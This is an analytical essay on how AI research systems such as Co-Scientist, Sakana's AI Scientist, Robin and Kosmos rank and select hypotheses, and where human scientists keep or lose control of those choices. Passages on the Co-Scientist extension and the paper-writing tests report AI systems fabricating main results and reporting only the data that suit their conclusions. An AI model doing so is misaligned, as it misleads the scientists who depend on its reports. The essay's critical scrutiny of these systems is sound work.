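The Evolution agent works on the top five hypotheses. It can find supporting literature, repair weak reasoning, simplify a hypothesis, combine it with others or use it as the starting point for something quite different. It can also redesign the proposed work to suit available technology. Each result enters the tournament as a new hypothesis and the original is kept unchanged, so a good hypothesis isn't lost if the revision is worse.

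This is a sensible safeguard, but it also increases the number of hypotheses derived from early leaders. If each of the top five produced one new version in each of four rounds, the pool would gain twenty hypotheses, all based on ones that were near the top at the time. The new versions also get priority in matches. A hypothesis that narrowly misses the top five gets no such help, and the difference between fifth and sixth place may depend on a single verdict.

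The Supervisor's allocation of work also depends on the tournament. It tracks, for instance, whether newly generated hypotheses do better than evolved ones in matches judged by the LLM, and shifts work towards the more successful method.

The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and summarises the recurring criticisms. The system appends this summary to other agents' prompts in the next round, which changes their instructions without changing the underlying model. For example, if reviewers of the ALS hypotheses kept objecting that nobody had named the exact phosphorylation site, later prompts would include that complaint and later hypotheses would probably name one. The system would in effect have acquired a criterion that neither the scientist nor the developers wrote. Because the summary draws only on criticisms already made, it would include a warning against trivial hypotheses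 only if some reviewer had complained of triviality.

Finally, the Meta-review agent builds a research overview from the top ten hypotheses. The overview describes promising directions, explains why they are important and suggests experiments, and the agent can format it like a page from a grant application. So the system does address importance explicitly at the end, but it does so by arguing for hypotheses it has already ranked highest. The scientist sees no such argument for hypotheses outside the top ten.

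### Who takes each decision

Several of the seven decisions between an aim and an experiment involve more than one decision-maker. The developers often write a rule, and the model decides how it applies to a particular ALS hypothesis.

| Decision | Who takes it in Co-Scientist | How a scientist can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | The scientist, subject to a safety check | Revise the goal after seeing the first hypotheses |
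| Fixing the criteria | The developers' defaults, plus the model's reading of the goal | Name other criteria in the goal |
| Weighing the criteria | The model, in each comparison | State priorities in words |
| Discarding ideas | The model, under the developers' review prompts | Submit a hypothesis that seems to be missing |
| Ordering the rest | The model's verdicts, under the developers' match rules | Review hypotheses by hand |
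| Choosing ideas for further work | The developers' top-five rule, applied to the model's ranking | Direct the system towards a line of research |
| Choosing what to test | The scientist | Test something lower on the list, or not on it |

A scientist who uses everything in the right-hand column can influence the result considerably. Manual reviews become part of the material the agents work from, so an expert who writes that a hypothesis concerns only a handful of patients is adding her own judgment of significance. But she can do this only for hypotheses she reads, and reading hundreds would use up the time the system was meant to save.

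The scientist's own hypotheses enter the tournament alongside the system's, where the LLM judge may rank them last and the Evolution agent may combine them with others. She can still test her idea whatever its rating.

How to weigh the criteria is the hardest decision for a scientist to take back from the system. She can write that usefulness to patients matters more than novelty, but she can't set a ratio or check that the model kept to one across several hundred comparisons. The written rationales help a little, because if they rarely mention patients, she has reason to suspect that her instruction had no effect.

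In the published leukaemia tests, expert scientists guided the validation and prioritised the experiments, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey that separates proposing an experiment from carrying it out. Co-Scientist supplied candidate drugs, and the experts decided which ones to test in the laboratory.

### Significance without a criterion

Google DeepMind presents the tournament as a way to find the "most impactful" of thousands of research directions, but impact is not among the five default criteria or the ALS attributes. If the tournament does favour impactful hypotheses, that preference must come from something other than these criteria and attributes.

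Significance can enter the process through the scientist's goal, which rules out vast numbers of trivial questions before the system starts, through the debate prompts, which mention utility and desirability, and through what the model has learned about what makes one hypothesis better than another. Language models are trained on papers, reviews and grant advice in which scientists explain why their work matters, so a model may well favor the more important hypothesis without being prompted to. If it does, it is making a judgment of significance that nobody requested, and nobody has decided how much that judgment should count. The judgment may also be conventional, since the arguments for importance that appear most often in print come from fashionable fields whose importance is already accepted.

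Some scientists will welcome the omission, because they want a machine to check the literature and find flaws but would rather decide for themselves what matters. This resembles the division of labour in Kitcher's well-ordered science, where experts supply the probabilities and other people supply the values. A system that kept to this division would report how novel, plausible and testable each hypothesis was, and leave the scientist to weigh those qualities along with importance.

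Co-Scientist doesn't keep to it. The tournament merges the criteria into a single order, and the overview covers only the top ten.

The scientist could add "importance for patients" to the ALS goal and run the system again. A very different top ten would show that the first run had given importance less weight than she wanted. An unchanged top ten would be harder to interpret, because the first ranking might already have reflected importance, or the model might be unable to identify which hypotheses are important, and its rationales would sound much the same either way.

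### Release to researchers and the August 2026 extension

In February 2025 Google announced a trusted tester programme for Co-Scientist, at first open only to research organisations. The testers came to include doctoral students, industry researchers and Nobel laureates, according to *Gemini for Science*, Google's overview of its research tools. On 19 May 2026 Google DeepMind announced Hypothesis Generation, an experimental version for individual researchers, with access to begin over the following weeks. Companies such as Daiichi Sankyo and Bayer Crop Science, along with US national laboratories, had been previewing a version for large organisations.

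The announcement says users are responsible for any decisions they make with the system's outputs. It also says the developers tested the system for possible misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work, then added new safety classifiers, programs that flag unethical research goals and limit the release of dangerous information. Scientists therefore choose their goals within limits set by Google, though few people would object to those limits.

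Three months later, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) described a configuration of Co-Scientist that goes beyond hypotheses to plan experiments, carry out some of them and write papers. The Google researchers tried it in materials science, biology and computer science. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarised The Decoder's report on the study, people led the materials work, shared the biology work with the system, and left the computer science to it after the initial set-up.

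In materials science, the goal was a safer way to make MXenes, extremely thin sheets of metal carbides or nitrides that chemists usually produce with hazardous etching. Co-Scientist worked with a semi-automated reactor that grows materials from hot gases. After 25 rounds of human feedback, its recipe produced a layered material that resembled the target, although the team has yet to confirm the atomic structure. In other experiments, the system adapted recipes for three thin semiconductors to the laboratory's equipment in minutes instead of days, and all three grew at the first attempt. The crystals were smaller and less even than those from optimised recipes, and people still had to load the samples. Co-Scientist took over much of the experimental design, but people still chose the goal, and their 25 rounds of comments on the MXene work gave them a large say in which recipes to pursue.

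The biological task left the system less room to choose a direction. It had to predict the patterns that colonies of engineered *E. coli* bacteria would form at different concentrations of a chemical. The system built its own image-analysis program, and its predictions matched unpublished laboratory results on three of four measures of shape. The researchers acknowledge that it was filling gaps between known conditions and had not shown that it could predict a new biological system.

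In computer science, Co-Scientist made far more of the decisions. Once people had set up the task, it designed a medical question-answering system called Agent_H without further help. Agent_H sorts incoming questions, writes many candidate answers in parallel and refines them. To produce such a design, a system has to decide which ideas to drop, which to develop and which to test. A scientist would otherwise make those choices from the shortlist or in the laboratory, but here no person had to read a shortlist.

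A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, can replace the scientist's judgment in this kind of work. Agent_H outscored six leading models on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Three physicians then compared its answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, without knowing which system had written which. Agent_H was significantly better in only one of nine categories, the risk of harmful answers. The automatic grader's scores also agreed poorly with the physicians' judgments. Reducing harm is a real gain, perhaps the one patients would care about most, but the benchmark lead poorly predicted how much better physicians would find the system.

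Extending the system to write papers required different checks. One part of the system compares the numbers in a draft with the records of the code that produced them, and removes claims that don't match. The training or search rewards also penalise fabrication and plagiarism. To test these reliability modules, 30 experts wrote 450 reviews of 150 machine-generated papers without knowing which system had produced each one. They found fabricated main results in 4 per cent of the papers written with the modules, against 46 per cent without them and 90 per cent for a comparison system. A safety filter refused 98.7 per cent of harmful research directions.

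Schmidgall told The Decoder that two faults remained. Some papers describe methods that differ from the code that ran, and the system tends to report the data that suit its conclusions. Choosing which results to report is not one of the seven choices, because it comes after the experiment. The check on numbers can confirm that every figure in a paper came from a real run, but a reader would also need the records of the other runs to learn what the system left out.

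## How Sakana's AI Scientist picks its own research ideas

Sakana's AI Scientist runs experiments that are programs, so once people give it a topic, it can propose ideas, test them, write a paper about each one and review the paper without anyone reading a shortlist of ideas. Its developers released the first version in August 2024 and the second in April 2025, and a paper covering both appeared in *Nature* in March 2026.

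### Scores that decide nothing

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the system. It starts from a template, a short working program that people wrote for one area of machine learning. One of the three templates trains a small language model, and another trains diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The third is for studying grokking, in which a model's accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after it has learned its training examples. People also supply one or two seed ideas.

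The language model receives the code, the ideas so far and an instruction to act as an ambitious PhD student. The prompt requires an "impactful and creative" idea that the code can test and that has "wider significance", which is not one of Co-Scientist's default criteria. In a single reply, the model gives a title and an experimental plan and rates its own idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The prompt includes an instruction to be cautious and realistic, but no description of what would earn a 5 or a 9. The model then has up to three rounds to revise the idea.

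These are the seed idea and the first four ideas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet added in one grokking run.

| Idea: how grokking depends on ... | Interestingness | Feasibility | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| batch size (seed idea) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| model size | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| the optimisation method | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| bias in the training data | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| noise in the training data | 9 | 8 | 9 |

All four of the model's ideas score 8 or 9 for interestingness, so the scores would hardly distinguish between them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that language models can overestimate their ideas on all three qualities.

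The scores don't determine which ideas the system runs, so an idea rated 9 for interestingness gets no priority over one rated 3. Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested the system independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025) and found that it made no further use of the scores. Only a separate true-or-false label, "novel", affected what happened next. The scores might still influence later ideas, because each new prompt includes the earlier ones, presumably with their ratings, and the model may imitate those it rated highly.

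### What narrows the list

To set the label, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for up to ten rounds and sees the abstracts of the top ten results each time. Its instructions are to be a harsh critic and to call an idea novel if a sufficient search finds no paper that overlaps with it significantly. A badly chosen search query can miss overlapping papers and so makes the idea more likely to be labelled novel.

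Lu and colleagues ran the three templates with four language models. Adding up their tables gives these totals:

| Stage | Ideas remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed, including seeds | 616 |
| Labelled novel | 515 |
| Experiments completed | 317 |
| Paper completed | 290 |

The novelty check removed 101 ideas and failed experiments removed 198, so the strongest filter was whether a coding assistant could get the experiment to run. This tends to favour simple ideas, and the developers note that the system's creative and promising ideas are often too hard for it to implement.

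Each model also checked its own ideas. On the grokking template, GPT-4o passed all 51 of its ideas while Llama 3.1 passed 36 of 51, which may mean only that GPT-4o's check was more lenient. Different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas, and a search of published papers can't detect this repetition.

### An independent test of the novelty check

Beel and colleagues had the first version work on reducing the energy used by recommender systems (software that suggests films or products), a topic they knew well. A computer science student spent about 15 hours building the template. The system proposed ten ideas, the researchers added two seed ideas, and the system labelled all twelve novel.

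Several of the ideas were well known. One was micro-batching, which means training a model on small portions of data at a time. Another was a seed idea called e-fold cross-validation, a way of testing a model with less computation, which the researchers knew was already in the literature. The system labelled it novel and later wrote a paper on it that cited none of the existing work. Semantic Scholar listed papers using exactly that name, so a search for the idea's title should have found them.

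Twelve ideas on one topic can't establish an error rate. The novelty check had occasionally rejected an idea in earlier trials, and Beel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the twelve may have been new to recommender systems, even if they weren't new to machine learning. Still, the check failed on easy cases, and it was the only judgment by the system that could keep an idea from being tested.

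Five of the twelve experiments never ran successfully. One of the resulting papers claimed its method was energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had risen. It didn't discuss whether the one-second saving was statistically reliable or practically useful. A system that doesn't consider this after seeing the result is unlikely to have judged well beforehand whether the experiment was worth running.

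Sakana's later work addresses some of these criticisms. The second version searches the literature while writing an idea, and the *Nature* paper lists "naive or underdeveloped ideas" and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures. Many comparable systems disclose even less about novelty. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that only 38 per cent reported any method of verifying novelty, though the survey's coders agreed less often about novelty than about whether a system had released its code.

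### The 2025 version: a search within each idea

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a template in *The AI Scientist-v2*, so people can supply just a description of a topic, such as a workshop's call for papers. The system prompts the model for "high-impact" ideas that resemble "exciting grant proposals", each based on a simple question and affordable for an academic laboratory. The model searches the literature at least once, then writes a proposal with a hypothesis, related work, experiments and risks.

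The second version drops the self-given scores. In a reflection step, the model has to consider each proposal's quality, novelty and feasibility, along with anything else it thinks important, and then improve the text. It also has to make new proposals differ from earlier ones, but it is not asked to choose between them or to give a separate verdict on novelty. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), which compares novelty checks, could use the first version's check ready-made but had to extract the second version's from the reflection step.

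The system now does its ranking within each project, through a tree search. Each node of the tree is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and plots. The system runs several versions in parallel, tries to repair those that fail, and uses a language model to choose which working version to develop further, based on its performance, how its training went and the quality of its plots. The search has four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablation studies, which remove or vary one component at a time to see what it contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next.

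In one run, the idea was to stop image classifiers from relying on shortcuts by slowing the learning of certain features. The first node built a dataset of handwritten digits in which colour gave a misleading clue. Later nodes fixed a crash, balanced the combinations of colour and digit, and added photographs of birds. The search greatly improved the test of the idea but never compared the idea with another. It can test a trivial question just as carefully, with dozens of experiments and well-labelled plots.

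### How well the automated reviewer matches people

Both versions finish with an automated reviewer, a language model that follows the review guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the original design, the reviewer's scores could guide the next round of ideas, but Lu and colleagues generated all the ideas for the published runs without waiting for reviews, so the reviewer did not influence which ideas the system tried.

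The 2024 review form includes a score for significance, but the overall recommendation also depends on many other factors. The AI Scientist had rated one of its diffusion ideas 9 out of 10 for interestingness. The reviewer gave the finished paper 3 out of 4 for significance but still recommended rejection, partly because the experiments used only simple data and the method lacked a theoretical justification.

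The developers tested the reviewer against real decisions by ICLR, another leading conference. They first used GPT-4o on 500 papers submitted for 2022. For the *Nature* paper, Yamada and colleagues used o4-mini and combined five reviews into one decision. They tested this version on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a second set from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. They compared the results with a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so a reviewer that rejects every paper scores 50 per cent.

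| Reviewer | Accepted papers it should have rejected | Rejected papers it should have accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2022 papers | 31% | 39% | 65% |
| o4-mini, 2017–2024 papers | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| o4-mini, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Second human committee | 17% | 52% | 66% |

"Should have" here means only that the conference, or the first committee, decided otherwise. Percentages in the first column are of all papers that people rejected, and those in the second are of all papers that people accepted.

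The last two rows have the same balanced accuracy but opposite errors. The human committee rejected about half of the papers its counterpart accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers the conference rejected. The developers describe the two as comparable, which is true of their balanced accuracy. But for sorting many machine-written papers, a reviewer that accepts half of the bad ones is much less useful than a strict one.

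Small changes to the prompt can reverse this leniency. When told to reject papers if uncertain, the reviewer wrongly accepted 18 per cent of papers instead of 45, and wrongly rejected 41 per cent instead of 15. Its balanced accuracy barely changed, so the developers' choice of wording mainly affected which kind of mistake it made more often.

Sakana AI also emphasises that the reviewer beat human agreement on the 2025 papers, with an F1 score of 0.67 against 0.49 for the human committee. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are correct with the share of acceptable papers it finds. But a high F1 is easier to get when more of the papers are acceptable, and the conference had accepted 44 per cent of the 2025 papers, compared with 27 per cent in the human experiment. A program that accepted every 2025 paper would score 2 × 0.44/(1 + 0.44), or 0.61, still above the committee's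 score. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two sets of papers could explain the result.

Beel and colleagues got very different results from the earlier reviewer. It rejected all seven papers the system had written for them and nine of ten papers by people, although conference reviewers had accepted five of those ten. Ten papers are too few to overturn the larger tests, but they suggest that the reviewer's strictness varies considerably with its model and settings.

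### Three papers at a workshop

The developers also submitted three papers generated by the second version to the ICLR 2025 workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects disappointing and negative results in deep learning. The organisers agreed to the test and told the human reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones.

One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which placed it in roughly the top 45 per cent of submissions. The organisers said they would most likely have accepted it, but the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand to do with any machine-written paper that passed. The other two fell short of acceptance. The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, so on average about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. The developers' own reviewers judged none of the three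 good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 per cent.

People chose which papers to submit. In the 2025 preprint, Yamada and colleagues write that the system generated about forty ideas, from which they picked three for their fit with the workshop and their "potential interest". They ran each idea several times and submitted the best manuscript. The supplement to the *Nature* paper lists 25 ideas in core machine learning and 136 in applied areas, followed by 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups. It describes selecting for fit, feasibility, working code and correct formatting, and doesn't mention interest. According to both accounts, nobody edited the text or the code of the chosen papers.

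Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, among many others. This is a fair defence of the claim that a machine wrote the papers, but it doesn't show that a machine could have picked them out. The automated reviewer scored all three below the bar under its usual conference standard. After the developers adjusted its prompt for a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers also favoured. That result is encouraging, but picking one of the three at random would have matched the human reviewers' choice a third of the time.

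### Good enough to accept, important enough to do?

The successful paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as arithmetic expressions that were not in a model's training data. The system proposed penalising a network for large changes in its internal representation from one step to the next, to encourage it to learn the parts separately. The penalty did not significantly improve results and sometimes made them worse.

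The scores show that three reviewers found the paper clear and sound enough for a workshop for negative results. They are weaker evidence that the paper was significant. The reviewers agreed that the topic was important, but an important topic includes many unimportant questions. The workshop organisers had also chosen the theme, and people had picked the idea from a longer list.

The reviewers' main criticism also bears on significance. They asked why anyone should have expected the penalty to help. Ruling out the Higgs boson would have mattered because physicists had strong reasons to expect it to exist. If there was little reason to expect this penalty to work, researchers learn little from its failure.

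When the developers inspected the experiment's code, they also found that about 57 per cent of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, so the test was a poor measure of how the network handled new combinations. They still considered the paper a borderline acceptance for a workshop. Reviewers in this kind of peer review judge whether a paper is good enough to present, so a paper can pass without anyone deciding that its question deserved the work more than the ideas that weren't pursued.

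### Testing first and choosing later

A person normally reads Co-Scientist's ranking before anyone runs a biological experiment. The AI Scientist can go straight from idea to experiment because its experiments are cheap. Lu and colleagues estimated that a paper from the first version cost about $10 to $15, and Beel and colleagues spent about $6 and three and a half hours of human work per paper. Peirce wanted scientists to choose hypotheses carefully because testing one took so much time and money. At $15 a test, it can cost less to run every idea that passes the novelty check than to pay an expert to rank them.

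The expert is then needed to judge the finished papers. Suppose the system writes 100 papers, of which a conference would accept 20. At the error rates measured on 2025 papers, the automated reviewer would pass about 17 of those 20 and about 42 of the other 80. Someone would still have to read those 59 papers, most of them not worth accepting, and decide which results mattered. Judging them is easier than judging bare hypotheses because the results are in, but each paper takes longer to read and may contain errors that only an inspection of the code would reveal.

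## How FutureHouse's Robin chooses what to test

Robin's experiments use living cells. In its main case, the cells had to grow until they covered the bottom of the dish, then stay there for seven more days before anyone could add a drug. Because this preparation is slow, Robin ranks its ideas before testing, as Co-Scientist does.

Robin starts with much less direction than Co-Scientist. The scientist who gave Co-Scientist the ALS goal had already named a protein complex and a type of chemical change. Ghareeb and colleagues gave Robin only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD). Robin proposed which part of the disease to target, how to measure success and which drugs to try, so it chose the experimental question as well as the candidate answers.

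### Choosing the question

Robin uses three specialised agents. Crow writes short literature summaries, Falcon writes longer ones, and Finch analyses data. Robin first wrote general questions about dry AMD for Crow to answer. After reviewing 151 papers, it proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with an assay, a laboratory test that would show whether a drug acts on that mechanism. Crow then reported on how central each mechanism was to the disease, whether researchers had already used the assay to find drugs, and what its weaknesses were.

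An LLM judge compared the ten reports in pairs. Since each assay was tied to one mechanism, the judge was also choosing between explanations of the disease. The winning proposal was to look for drugs that strengthen phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells at the back of the eye that supports the light-sensing cells. In phagocytosis, RPE cells engulf and digest the worn-out material that the light-sensing cells shed. This process weakens with age and is especially poor in people with AMD. Robin suggested giving RPE cells fluorescent material and measuring how much they take in.

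The choice of assay decided which drugs could succeed. A drug that protected the retina in a way the assay didn't measure would fail, even if it would have saved more patients' sight. A language model then turned the winning assay into a written research goal for the next stage, much like the goals that Co-Scientist's users type themselves.

The assay judge is prompted to prefer simple tests with quick results that directly measure what cells do, and to strongly prefer biological relevance. Laboratories have good reasons to want simple, quick tests, but this preference also affects which explanation of the disease they pursue. Dry AMD develops over many years. A mechanism that depends on slow changes across several tissues is hard to reproduce in a dish within a few hours, so it would probably rank below phagocytosis even if it did more damage in patients.

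### Ranking thirty drugs

Crow then reviewed about 400 papers on RPE phagocytosis and existing treatments, and Robin proposed 30 drugs. Falcon wrote a long report on each drug so the judge could compare them.

For a list of up to 25 items, the judge compares every possible pair, which is at most 300 pairs. For longer lists, Robin picks 300 pairs at random, so each of the 30 drugs was compared with 20 of the other 29 on average. Robin then estimates each drug's strength with the Bradley–Terry model. Early results don't affect how many comparisons a drug gets, and Robin doesn't rewrite the leaders during the tournament. This makes its ranking easier to interpret than that of Co-Scientist, which gives the leaders extra matches and creates improved versions of them.

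The judge has to pick the drug with the better chance of succeeding in the experiment and eventually becoming a viable therapy. Its prompt lists five grounds for the decision:

1. Evidence. Results in patients or animals count heavily, especially for the same disease or a closely related one.
2. Mechanism. The drug should act in a clear, plausible and direct way on the cause of the disease.
3. Safety. A drug that doctors already use safely has a large advantage.
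4. Feasibility. The experiment should be sound, and the drug should be able to reach the right tissue.
5. Novelty. This counts only if the evidence and the safety record are good enough.

The prompt gives evidence the highest priority and safety a high priority, but assigns no numerical weights. Co-Scientist's comparison prompts leave the priorities to the model.

Nearly all of these grounds concern the chance of success. None explicitly concerns the size of the benefit, such as whether a drug would restore sight or only slow its loss, though a closing phrase about "the most potential for treating" the disease could include it.

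The emphasis on evidence also works against novelty. Robin is prompted to propose compounds that nobody has tested against the disease, but the judge then favors positive results from patients. Ghareeb and colleagues also had Robin list ten candidates for each of ten other diseases. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, is third on the glaucoma list. The list for non-alcoholic steatohepatitis, a liver disease, begins with resmetirom, which US regulators approved for that disease in 2024. Both drugs treat the diseases they are listed for, but a laboratory looking for a new treatment would learn little from these suggestions.

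### A judge modelled on experts

The five grounds came indirectly from specialists' choices. The specialists compared Robin's drug hypotheses in pairs and picked the one they thought better from each pair. The researchers gave these choices to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote a prompt intended to make Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose as the specialists had.

This method is useful because experts often can't say how they weigh safety against evidence, but their choices partly show it. The same choices can have several explanations, though, and the prompt is one model's interpretation of what the experts wanted. If the specialists favoured approved drugs partly because they recognised the names, Gemini might have recorded that as a preference for safety.

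Ghareeb and colleagues tested the result by comparing the judge's top ten hypotheses with the experts' top ten. On average, the lists shared 7.25 hypotheses. Two random selections of ten from a list of 30 would share 3.3 on average, so the judge's ranking clearly reflected some of the experts' preferences. The measure ignores order within the top ten, which matters to a laboratory that can test only five drugs. It would also help to know how much the experts' own top tens overlapped, since that would show how much agreement to expect.

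The researchers also repeated some comparisons. The judge picked the same hypothesis again 88 per cent of the time. The experts did so 61 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Suppose an expert favours one hypothesis in every pair and picks it with the same probability q each time. She then repeats her choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², so a repeat rate of 61 per cent means she picks the hypothesis she favours only about 73 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 94 per cent for the judge.

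A consistent judge needs fewer comparisons to produce a stable ranking, but consistency is not evidence of good judgment. A program that always chose the drug with the longer report would be 100 per cent consistent. The experts' inconsistency may also have been reasonable, if many of the pairs were nearly equal and gave them no strong reason to choose either drug. Their inconsistency partly averages out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias in the judge does not.

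The preprint also doesn't state whether the test used different comparisons from those used to write the prompt. If they were the same, the 7.25 shows how well the prompt captures choices that Gemini had already seen, and performance on new drugs could be worse. The overlap would matter less than in many machine learning tests, because the prompt contains general principles and no drug names, so it could hardly encode the answers. The principles could still reflect preferences that suit one list of drugs and mislead on another.

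Ghareeb and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments with those of experts only for drugs. The model also ranked the assays, using a different prompt, and the choice of assay determined what counted as a promising drug. They report no comparison between its choice of assay and anyone else's.

### What people chose and changed

The researchers took their first drugs from the top of Robin's ranking. The preprint names five: exendin-4, fingolimod, MFGE8, Y-27632, and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA, although the published prompt asks for single drugs. Rodriques and colleagues put the number tested in the first round at ten. Ten would fit better than five, because the preprint's list of compounds contains 20 treatments, counting the combination as one, and the second round tested ten. If so, the researchers went further down the ranking than the preprint suggests.

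The researchers also changed the measurement. Robin had suggested giving the cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, which RPE cells clear away in the eye. They instead used beads that glow after a cell has swallowed them, because the beads were available, but this made the assay less like the disease.

People also turned Robin's outline into a working protocol, chose the doses from the literature, and wrote detailed instructions for Finch, including a recommended statistical test. FutureHouse therefore overstates Robin's role when it describes the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven. The description is more accurate for the largest choices after the disease itself, since Robin proposed the mechanism, the type of assay and the drugs.

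### The laboratory results

In the first round, Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. This compound blocks rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. The result was not very surprising, because earlier laboratory work had shown that Y-27632 could restore phagocytosis in RPE cells, and Robin's search had found a paper reporting a similar effect in cells from human donors. Another of the top five, MFGE8, also served as the positive control, a treatment researchers include because they expect it to work. A judge told to put evidence first will tend to select candidates like these.

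Robin then recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. The treated cells showed a threefold increase in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Ghareeb and colleagues consider ABCA1 a possible new drug target, and they learned more from this result than they would have from another confirmation of the drug's effect.

The second round produced ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor. Finch calculated that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with control cells, while a human analysing the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. According to the preprint, the two methods were similar apart from a correction for background signal, which proved minimal, so the gap remains unexplained. Both analyses support an effect, but the two estimates would justify very different spending on the next experiment.

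Finch also found that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632. The researchers tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, and they acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

The experiments can't show how much the ranking helped, because nobody reports testing a sample of drugs from the bottom of the list. If Robin's 30 proposals were all sensible, five random ones might have included an equally good drug. No one tried any of the nine rejected assays either. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal" across the field, and Robin's main case fits that description.

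The *Nature* version of May 2026 added stronger biological evidence. Ghareeb and colleagues report validation in primary human RPE stem cells, which come from human tissue rather than a long-established laboratory line. They also describe a second mechanism that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed before, in which the compound KL001 increases phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm. KL001 has never been used in people, so the drug judge's safety criterion would count against it. Nature Asia adds that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

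### How obvious was ripasudil?

Scientists argued more about ripasudil than about any other part of the work. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the preprint led scientists to discuss earlier proposals to use ROCK inhibitors against AMD. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording searched online to see if anyone had already explored the idea. He thought the FutureHouse team would readily admit that "anyone in the field would have known" it was a meaningful hypothesis.

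FutureHouse's claim is narrower than the one Kording doubted. Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet AMD, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. FutureHouse says that, to its knowledge, no one had proposed them for dry AMD, and that it would have been very hard for people to come up with the idea without its agents. It also acknowledges that ripasudil was not comparable to "move 37", which astonished expert players when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

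Both sides could be right, because an idea can be absent from the literature and still seem sensible to specialists as soon as they hear it. Robin combined a known effect of ROCK inhibitors on RPE cells with a known fault in AMD, and Ghareeb and colleagues describe it as synthesising insights already present in the literature. Its method is well suited to finding such connections.

Andrew White, one of FutureHouse's founders, replied that people could debate whether the hypothesis was obvious, but that the result would help patients in the end. This appeal to practical significance is fair in principle, because patients don't care whether the idea for their treatment was obvious. But no patient with dry AMD has benefited yet, and if the hypothesis was obvious, someone else might have tested it soon anyway, in which case Robin's contribution would be the time it saved.

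### Kosmos and two kinds of significance

In November 2025 Edison Scientific, a company spun out of FutureHouse, released Robin's successor, Kosmos. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system takes a dataset and a broad objective, works for up to 12 hours and then writes three or four reports. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. It works in cycles and, after each one, chooses up to ten analyses and literature searches for the next. It therefore decides many times in a run what is worth pursuing, and in the original version scientists could not intervene between cycles.

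To measure Kosmos's accuracy, the developers asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing its code or sources. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
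| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Nineteen interpretations are a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. The drop still matters, because a system's interpretations explain what its results mean. Mitchener and colleagues think the likely cause is that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as strong. That depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. For example, a trial with half a million patients in each group could detect that a drug lowered blood pressure by a tenth of a millimetre of mercury, which is too little to benefit anyone. Kosmos searches large datasets for hours, so it has many opportunities to find effects that are real but trivial, as well as some that are due only to chance.

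Kosmos's developers, Rodriques and Hinks (2025), warn users that it often pursues "statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings", and they often run it several times on one objective. Collaborating scientists reported that longer runs produced more valuable findings, but the developers found that longer runs are also more likely to go astray. They suspect that beyond some length, a run's value would start to fall.

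One of the published discoveries shows how a system can rank by evidence alone. Kosmos had to explain how certain DNA variants protect people from type 2 diabetes. Without any instruction to do so, it invented a score for ranking 7,925 variants:

score = P × (1 + C + E)

P is the estimated probability that the variant itself causes the effect, C counts how many of three kinds of data agree with it, and E adds up to two points for evidence that the variant disturbs the binding of proteins that control genes. The highest possible score is 1 × (1 + 3 + 2) = 6, and Kosmos focused on a variant with that score. Every term measures the strength of evidence, so a variant with a tiny effect on diabetes risk could also score 6.

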